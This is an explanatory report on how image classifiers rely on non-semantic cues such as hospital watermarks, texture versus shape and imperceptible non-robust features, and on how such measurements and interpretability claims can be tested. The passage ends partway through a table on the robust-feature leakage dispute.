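# Measuring how much a classifier uses non-semantic information, and testing whether an interpretability gain is real

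## What counts as non-semantic information, and what a measurement of it can show

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs on example inputs agree with labels that people have supplied. Because training optimises only this agreement, if faint compression noise or a stamp in the corner of an image correlates with a label, the network can come to depend on it just as it can on the object a person would look at.

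Semantic information is content that a person would recognise as evidence about the label. Non-semantic information also predicts the label, but a person would not recognise it as evidence. The difference matters for interpretability, the attempt to make models understandable to people, because a readable explanation is misleading if it leaves out content that the decision was based on.

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy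 one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Networks could also identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the images from each system. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana. The pooled score was higher than the score at either hospital system alone, as one would expect if the network gained by telling the hospitals apart. To check, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. A roughly tenfold imbalance raised the pooled score but brought no such gain in Indiana.

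### "Semantic" has no agreed definition

Floridi noted in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005) that philosophers had not agreed on what semantic information is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes the rival accounts. Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the information in a sentence by how unlikely it is to be true, so a contradiction scores highest. Floridi avoids that result by requiring information to be true. Both theories are about sentences, and neither helps to sort the pixels of an image into semantic and non-semantic.

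Communications engineers have a definition that does cover images. *Semantic Communications* (2022) defines semantic information as whatever in the source is relevant to the receiver's task. But if the task is to output the right label, a hospital stamp that predicts the label arguably counts as semantic information.

The machine-learning notion of a spurious feature, or shortcut, is different again. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. This definition doesn't depend on human judgement, so a stamp that kept predicting disease at every hospital would never count as spurious, even though it would be no evidence to a doctor. The field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut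 feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026).

Each experiment defines "semantic" by its procedure. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) treats photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, as meaningful and synthetic noise as meaningless. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, count the object's class as semantic and the camera and file settings as metadata. They studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier could recover the level of JPEG compression from those numbers, with over 80% accuracy for the best encoders, although people often cannot see the difference. Random compression levels reduced object recognition accuracy only slightly, but when the level was correlated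 with the class, accuracy rose or fell markedly in the more sensitive encoders.

The procedure used to separate semantic from non-semantic content can decide the result. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) separated the two by body region, blacking out parts of chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing, for all five conditions studied. This doesn't establish heavy use of non-semantic content, because images with the lungs hidden can still contain signs of disease. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can show beyond the edge of the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore had a radiology resident label 75 of the images, most of them masked, to see whether a person could still make the diagnosis on medical grounds.

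### Availability, preference and reliance

Three different quantities can all pass for a measure of how much a classifier "uses" a feature. Availability is the accuracy that a classifier g reaches when it receives one feature A and nothing else, with y as the true label:

availability of A = P[g(A) = y]

This quantity describes the data more than any particular model. For example, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that the backgrounds of photographs alone gave above-chance accuracy in every model tested (chance was 0.1%). Terms vary, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity "predictivity" and uses "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature.

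Preference requires conflict inputs, on which feature A points to label a and feature B to a different label b. For the classifier f under study,

preference for A = P[f(x) = a], over conflict inputs x

The preferences for A and B need not add up to one, since the classifier may predict a third label. Classifiers also don't always prefer the more predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data in which one feature indicated the label 90% of the time and another 85%. When they scaled the less predictive feature's signal up to 64 times the other's, deep networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The comparison with the optimal classifier matters because the two features were correlated, and even that classifier made some use of the less predictive one.

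Reliance is the share of accuracy that disappears when an experimenter suppresses the feature in otherwise ordinary inputs:

reliance on A = (clean accuracy − accuracy with A suppressed) ÷ clean accuracy

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, report the complement of this number, the fraction of accuracy that remains after suppression. They also rescale it to compare datasets with different numbers of classes, so that chance counts as zero, which amounts to dividing by clean accuracy minus chance. They argue for suppression because a conspicuous feature may determine the prediction when features conflict, even if the model depends on something else for ordinary images.

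### A hospital watermark

In a hypothetical set of X-rays, each image carries the watermark of one of two hospitals. Half the patients are sick, most of them at the first hospital. The watermark alone gives the right label for 95% of patients, and the visible signs of disease alone give it for 90%. The model labels an X-ray by its watermark if it has one, and by the visible signs of disease if it doesn't.

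| | Watermark | Visible disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | 95% | 90% |
| Preference in conflicts | 100% | 0% |
| Reliance | 5.3% | 0% |

Removing the watermark lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, a loss of 5.3% of the original accuracy (11% after the correction for chance). Hiding the disease but leaving the watermark does not lower accuracy. Removing both reduces accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, so removing each one separately can badly understate their combined contribution.

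The small loss in accuracy hides a larger change in behaviour. If the watermark and the visible signs err independently, they agree for 86% of patients, and removing the watermark changes none of those answers. It reverses the answers for the other 14%. Of all patients, 9.5% go from a right answer to a wrong one and 4.5% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by only 5 points.

Which figure matters depends on how the model's inputs will change. If someone crops out the watermarks, its accuracy falls by 5 points. If the model moves to a region where both hospitals see equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the visible signs of disease would have given 90%. Measuring the model's reliance on ordinary inputs does not predict this second drop.

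Trained classifiers show similar divergences. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid patterned overlays on small photographs from ten classes. Classifiers trained on images whose overlay always matched the class chose the overlay's class in 85.5% of conflicts. Removing the overlay cut their accuracy from 100% to 35.6%, a reliance of 0.64. Classifiers trained on degraded photographs, with overlays that also always matched the class, chose the overlay's class less often, in 77.3% of conflicts, but their accuracy fell from 83.6% to 12.9% without it, a reliance of 0.85. Some of that loss may come from never having seen a clear photograph. When the overlay had matched the class only at chance level, it was just clutter, and removing it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 65.9%, which made reliance negative.

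### Suppression needs a random baseline

An edit can hurt a classifier's performance just by making the image unlike anything in its training data. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits leave remnants of the suppressed feature and add artefacts, such as block edges when they shuffle pieces of an image. An experimenter can roughly estimate how much damage to expect by using a random baseline, which means repeating the procedure with something arbitrary in place of the feature of interest.

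*Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) does this for a classifier that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using scans of the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in the disease. A generative model was used to redraw every scan with the same hippocampal volume. Accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.530, close to guessing. Applying the same operation along random directions left accuracy at 0.816, so the editing itself had almost no effect on it.

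In a second task, classifying cell nuclei by type, equalising the nuclei's aspect ratio cut accuracy from 0.606 to 0.519. Using random directions instead cut it to 0.524, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the classifier depends on aspect ratio. Random controls also work for single edits. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapping the left/right markers between X-rays shifted the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

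### Testing dependence without editing anything

Some features cannot be edited in isolation. For example, changing the symmetry of a skin lesion also changes its area and border. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler proposed a test that needs only three values for each input: the feature X, the model's output P and the true label Y. The test checks whether P still varies with X among inputs with the same Y.

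Holding the label fixed prevents it from creating a correlation between the feature and the output. Sick patients tend to have the first hospital's watermark and tend to get the output "sick", so watermark and output would be correlated across all patients even if the model ignored watermarks. Among sick patients alone, the label can't explain a correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle states that if two things are statistically dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The output can't have caused the feature, because the input existed first. With the alternatives excluded, the feature must influence the output. In the watermark example, the dependence is total because the 5% of sick patients with the wrong watermark all get the output "healthy".

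Reimers and colleagues demonstrated the test on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns occur in every box and in no cross, but the network had only one filter, so it could detect only one of them. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the network's output. Once the researchers held the label fixed, only the pattern in the filter still did.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues then tested real skin-lesion classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias*. For each of 23 outputs, they took a majority vote of three statistical tests. They found that 22 outputs depended on colourful patches beside the lesion, which appear only in images of benign lesions in the image archive they used. As a control, they tested four features with little or no medical content, such as the lesion's orientation, and the vote flagged 2 of the 92 feature-output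 pairs. Both involved the image's number in the archive. Images from the same source are numbered consecutively, so these two results may not be false alarms.

Dependence found this way can still be indirect. The argument assumes that the feature being tested is independent of all other features in the image, but real features overlap. For example, the length of a lesion's border carries information about its area, so a classifier that responds only to area will appear to use border length. Coarse labels can also mislead. If the first hospital takes the most severe cases, its watermark will correlate with severity even among sick patients, and a model that judges only severity will appear to use the watermark. A positive result also doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the feature.

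### What makes an interpretability gain real

An interpretability gain is a claimed increase in how well people can understand a model, measured by testing people or by using an automatic scorer in their place. Such claims usually rest on a score, which can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding.

One check also applies the random baseline to the model, by replacing its trained weights with random values and seeing whether the score falls. If explanations of the random network score as well as those of the trained one, the score does not measure what the network learned in training. This has happened with some saliency maps (pictures that mark the supposedly important parts of an input).

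A second check is whether a trivial rule can achieve a similar score. For pneumonia detection, the hospital-only rule of Zech and colleagues scored 0.861, which makes the classifier's 0.931 less impressive. Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple model to birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray, without using any images, and reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. For an explanation score, the equivalent is a rule that ignores either the model or the explanation.

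It remains to test whether the gain helps people do anything. Experimenters can set a task with a known answer, such as predicting the model's output on a new input or finding a planted watermark, and compare people who have the explanation with people who do not. An explanation might depend on the trained weights and beat every trivial rule without making people better at either task. If an explanation reveals the model's output, people will predict that output more accurately without understanding the model any better, so the comparison group has to receive the same information about the output.

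## Texture and shape in photographs

Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether image networks recognise objects mainly by texture or by shape, partly because some experiments measure preference and others measure reliance. Texture means surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin. It is a borderline case of non-semantic information because a person would accept elephant skin as some evidence of an elephant, but would not call a cat an elephant just because its fur had been painted to look like elephant skin.

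Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the responses over many layers. The usual network is ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

### Cue conflict

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, to networks and people. The networks did much worse, which may be because they needed texture or because they had never seen such images in training. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more like photographs, with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

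They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. To combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin, the algorithm passes both through a trained network. It records the network's responses to the cat at each position, which preserve the layout. It also measures how strongly pairs of filters respond together across the whole picture of the skin, which preserves the pattern and discards the layout. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the image matches the cat in layout and the skin in pattern. ResNet-50 labelled one such image an Indian elephant, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

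The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made 1,280 combinations and left out of the analysis those whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The score is

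shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. People told to answer by texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

Shape bias is a form of preference, but it leaves out every image on which the classifier's answer matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also reported the share of such images for their own ResNet-50. It chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the images, the texture's for 48.4%, and something else for the remaining 39.9%. The first two figures give a shape bias of 19.5%.

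The texture preference seems to come from the training data rather than the design of CNNs. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on conflict images, the networks learned to label them by shape at least as easily as by texture. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with distorted colours, blur, noise and milder cropping raised its shape bias to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Geirhos and colleagues achieved a larger increase in shape bias, to 81%, by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Hermann and colleagues could also recover shape information from the later layers of networks that classified by texture, so these networks contained shape information but gave it little weight in their output.

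### Objections to cue conflict, and a ranking over all labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the conflict images are a poor way to measure a network's use of shape and texture. Style transfer defines shape and texture by a network's internal responses, which may not match what people mean by the words. They compared networks' results on the conflict images with their results on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Recognition of the "shape" cue correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the cue represents local contours better than whole outlines. Recognition of the "texture" cue also correlated with performance on the shape drawings, which suggests that the texture cue contains some shape information.

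The two cues also aren't equally visible. In one image, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, and they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The human shape bias of 95.9% must therefore be partly due to textures that people could not identify, though probably not entirely. If people had chosen each cue in proportion to how often they could name it, their shape bias would have been 78 ÷ (78 + 42), or 65%.

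Another objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network gets shapes or textures right. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at textures. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues applied an edge-detecting filter to half of the training images. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. Shape answers only rose from 11.7% to 12.8%, and without that gain the bias would still have reached 23.1%.

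Finally, the test uses only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't one of the 16, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, on average across CNNs, the top answer among all 1,000 classes matched the shape for 4% of conflict images and the texture for 21%. Restricting the answers to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. For ResNet-50, the restriction changed the ratio only slightly, from just under 0.2 to 0.22.

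Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, puts shape and texture into separate images. It contains 6,000 images, from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from the object's interior and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

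The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label)

For example, if the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.53. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and tenth place as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues compute sensitivity separately for shape and texture, and define shape preference as the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so its preference was almost exactly balanced. On the conflict images, the same network favoured texture by 78% to 22%.

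These results are compatible because REFINED-BIAS removes the conflict between shape and texture. A network may recognize shape and texture equally well when each appears alone and still rely on texture when both are present. The sensitivities are closer to what this report calls availability, measured in a network trained on ordinary photographs. The balance also depends on the choice of classes, since the ratio compares shape classes such as hourglasses with texture classes such as strawberries. With harder shapes, the same network would have appeared biased toward texture.

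Kim and colleagues checked whether REFINED-BIAS gave the expected results for 32 versions of ResNet-50. Four groups of these models had received training that ought to favour shape, and the test showed a significant shift towards shape in each group. When the test used less distinctive classes, none of the four shifts was significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that a test needs distinctive classes. Their finding may therefore not extend to the many objects that people recognise by shape and surface together.

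The separate sensitivities still reveal changes that don't show up in a ratio. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, greatly increased shape bias on the conflict images, from 0.22 to 0.74 in one of the most strongly trained networks. On REFINED-BIAS, that network's shape sensitivity was 0.43 and its texture sensitivity 0.50, both lower than in the ordinary ResNet-50, so it had become worse at using either cue in isolation.

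### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer covers the background of cue-conflict images with texture, as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to think of shape. A control by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the point about backgrounds. When they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, though they found these images harder to interpret.

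Burgert and colleagues dropped conflicts altogether and measured reliance, using these edits:

- To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the object as a whole (global shape). A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up its parts (local shape).
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
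- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The experiment used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any given photograph, for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons, or pressed a button marked "not clear".

The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and the version here is a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

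| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 therefore has a reliance of about 0.20 on texture, 0.17 on global shape and 0.72 on local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs aren't inherently biased towards texture, and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape. The method can detect dependence on texture. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, in which fields and housing estates look like textures, suppressing texture lowered its accuracy substantially.

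Burgert and colleagues selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues of the kind that a ResNet-50 uses, so the model can lose one and still answer correctly, which makes its measured reliance too low. Results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without this selection, fit that explanation for texture. Suppressing texture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 38%, compared with 20% on the selected photographs. Suppressing local shape reduced it by 76%, about the same as before. Selection may not be the only cause of the difference, since telling apart 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, is harder than telling apart 16 categories. ResNet-50 still depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for some classes, including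 corn, zebras and stone walls.

The scoring rule also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the standard ResNet-50's figures from 28% to 36% for local shape and from 80% to 84% for texture.

To estimate the effect of the block edges that shuffling adds, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from shuffled images and laid them over intact ones. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on the overlaid images and 0.07 on the shuffled ones. The edges alone therefore reduced the network's accuracy by over 40%, but they don't account for the whole drop. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the same overlay. The older network may appear to rely more on local shape partly because it is more sensitive to grid lines, although the lines also interrupt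 the object's contours.

### Matching edits by the damage they do

The accuracy a network loses when an image is edited depends both on how much the network uses the suppressed cue and on how much evidence about the class the edit destroys. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison by Burgert and colleagues does not separate these two factors. The edits did affect simple image statistics unequally. In a check by Burgert and colleagues, a bilateral filter similar to the one in their main experiment left 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape.

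Equalising those percentages would not solve the problem, because they don't measure evidence about the class. Jiang and colleagues show this by moving a photograph five pixels sideways. The shape measure falls sharply because the edges no longer line up with those in the original, but the object is as recognisable as before.

They propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an edit makes it to separate the categories. They first divide each image into regions of several sizes and use wavelets, a standard mathematical tool, to measure the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each region. This gives a long list of numbers for each image. The procedure is fixed in advance and uses no neural network. They then use the 800 clean images to find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. The same combinations map every image, clean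 or edited, to a point in a space of at most 15 dimensions.

In that space, let z be the position of an image, m the average position of its category, and M the average position of all images. Two sums describe the spread:

B = sum over all images of the squared distance from m to M

W = sum over all images of the squared distance from z to m

B is large when the categories lie far apart, and W is large when the images within each category are scattered. Separability is J = B ÷ W. If an edit merely halved every distance, B and W would both fall to a quarter and J would stay the same, which is right, because the categories would be no harder to tell apart. The index is the share of separability that the edit removes:

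SDI = 1 − (J for edited images ÷ J for clean images)

For a small example, take two cats and two dogs in a space with one dimension.

| | Cats | Dogs | B | W | J | SDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Mildly warped | 0.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 9.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Strongly warped | 0, 4 | 6, 10 | 36 | 16 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

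In the clean row, the categories average 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so each of the four images contributes 3² = 9 to B and 1² = 1 to W. Blurring pulls the categories together, while warping scatters the images within them. Blurring and mild warping do equal damage by this index. If a network loses more accuracy from the blur, Jiang and colleagues therefore infer that it relies more on what blurring removes. Comparing the blur with the strong warp would favour the opposite conclusion only because the strong warp does more damage.

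Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, and of a grid distortion, which smoothly bends the image. They tested five CNNs over the range of SDI values that both edits could produce. At similar SDI values, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

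The matching probably did not produce this reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. In a pilot test before any matching, they compared one setting of each edit, and four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, which had kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion.

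The new shape edit, grid distortion, is the more likely cause of the disagreement. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, and rotating the pieces instead of shuffling them, and the overall pattern for ordinary photographs stayed the same. Grid distortion harms a network less than shuffling does: ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion but 28% under the 6×6 shuffle, even though the two edits disturbed the edge measures by roughly similar amounts. The two experiments used different sets of trained weights and somewhat different scoring, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Distorting a photograph of a dog leaves the eye, ear and muzzle connected, while shuffling may cut them apart and scatter them. Computing the shuffle's SDI and comparing the shuffle with a blur of equal SDI would show how much of the disagreement comes from unequal damage.

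The index also depends on its handcrafted features, which record patterns at particular places in the image. Bending the image changes these features even when a person would still see the same object. If this makes the SDI overstate the damage from bending, the matched distortions were too gentle, and networks would keep more accuracy under them whether or not they relied on texture. Jiang and colleagues found broadly consistent trends with three other measures of separability, but this does not test the choice of features.

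The method also has a statistical problem because it chooses its separating space using only 800 images, with up to 512 numbers per image, and then uses the same images as the clean reference. With so many numbers, it can separate the categories partly by accidental features of those particular photographs. New, unedited photographs of the same categories would probably have lower separability, and therefore a positive SDI, even without damage. Measuring their SDI would provide a baseline.

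Human accuracy is another possible yardstick, and it fits a definition of semantic information based on what people recognise. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people lost 24% of their accuracy under local shape suppression and 2% under texture suppression, which suggests that local shape suppression was the more damaging edit. Which edit exposes the greater weakness in the standard ResNet-50 depends on how one adjusts for this difference. The model lost 49 percentage points more than people did under local shape suppression and 18 points more under texture suppression, so local shape is its greater weakness by subtraction. The order reverses by division, since the model lost about three times as much as people under local shape suppression and about ten times as much under texture suppression. The second ratio is unstable because the human loss was so close to zero.

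### What separating preference from reliance settles

The results of Geirhos and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues are compatible. When texture and shape conflict, ResNet-50 chooses texture in 78% of the images it classifies by either cue. It can still lose only a fifth of its accuracy when texture is weakened in ordinary photographs, where shape usually indicates the same class. The hypothetical watermark classifier likewise had a strong preference for one cue but relied on it little. Kim and colleagues found an even balance, but they measured how well ResNet-50 uses each cue by itself, so their result fits both.

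In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an image network to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up mainly edges. The new network chose shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, and shuffling pieces of the image hurt its performance more than an ordinary network's. Kihara and colleagues describe this as a shift of preference towards shape and do not claim that reliance on texture strictly fell.

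Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both measured reliance, so their disagreement remains. It is also still unclear how much standard CNNs rely on texture. ResNet-50's loss was 20% with a bilateral filter on the selected photographs, 38% with a similar filter on all of ImageNet, and 36% with one setting of Gaussian blur.

The experimenters also define texture and shape differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is any pattern whose statistics are the same all over the picture, so a photograph crowded with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for fine detail and repetitive patterns, and count the structure of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by their necks and labels, wherever these appear, could therefore count as texture-driven in one experiment and as driven by local shape in the other. "Shape"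 is ambiguous too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports tests of 86 networks for sensitivity to the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Neither shape bias nor ImageNet accuracy fully explained the differences in this sensitivity, so a network that prefers shape when shape and texture conflict may still be poor at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

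## Image patterns that people cannot see

Image networks can also use patterns that, unlike elephant skin, are too faint for people to notice. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, an altered photograph of a dog looks the same as before to a person, but the network labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations often work by changing patterns that do predict the class in ordinary photographs. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as flaws in the networks, caused for instance by overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training images.

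### Robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most harmful change δ in a set Δ of allowed small changes:

useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

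robustly useful: E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E stands for the average over all images and their labels. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose that feature A is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and that no allowed change can move it by more than 0.1. Its usefulness is 1, and its robust usefulness is 0.9. Feature B is also +1 or −1, but it has the right sign for only 80% of the animals, and an allowed change can move it by 2. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the worst allowed change lowers this to −1.4. B is non-robust because it then points to the wrong class.

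Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs from ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes with a length of up to 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

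The formulas don't mention people, but they relate to human perception because people still recognise the original class after such a small change. Semantic information here therefore means whatever survives the change. This definition identifies only some non-semantic information. For example, a hospital watermark on an X-ray is clear enough to survive a small change, so it would count as a robust feature even though it is non-semantic.

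Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous because every dataset has some by this standard. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows one way this can happen. If you mix a robust, useful feature with a useless one that small input changes can alter greatly, the mixture is useful but not robust, even though all its predictive value comes from the robust part.

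### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify ordinary photographs:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class.
3. They altered the image, within the allowed limit, so that the network assigned it to the target class. The algorithm takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that most favours the target.
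4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label. An image that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In the random-target version, each image's target is a random class. In the fixed-target version, the target is always the class listed after the image's own, so the target is "deer" for every cat and "dog" for every deer. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

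| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dog breeds. If the test images follow the same proportions, always predicting "dog" would score 58%. But training on the relabelled images doesn't favour that strategy, because the random targets are evenly spread and the fixed-target version labels every dog as something else.

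The test photographs are unaltered, so the patterns the new network learned from the alterations must also occur in natural photographs and correlate with the correct class there. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

### The leakage dispute

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features, which the new network might learn from.

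In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that this can happen in the random-target version. Their example is a feature like A above, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and can change by only 0.1. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the example works out as follows.

| Image | New label | Feature after alteration | Share of images, random target | Share of images, fixed target |
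| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | cat | 1.1 | 25% | 0% |
| Cat | dog | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
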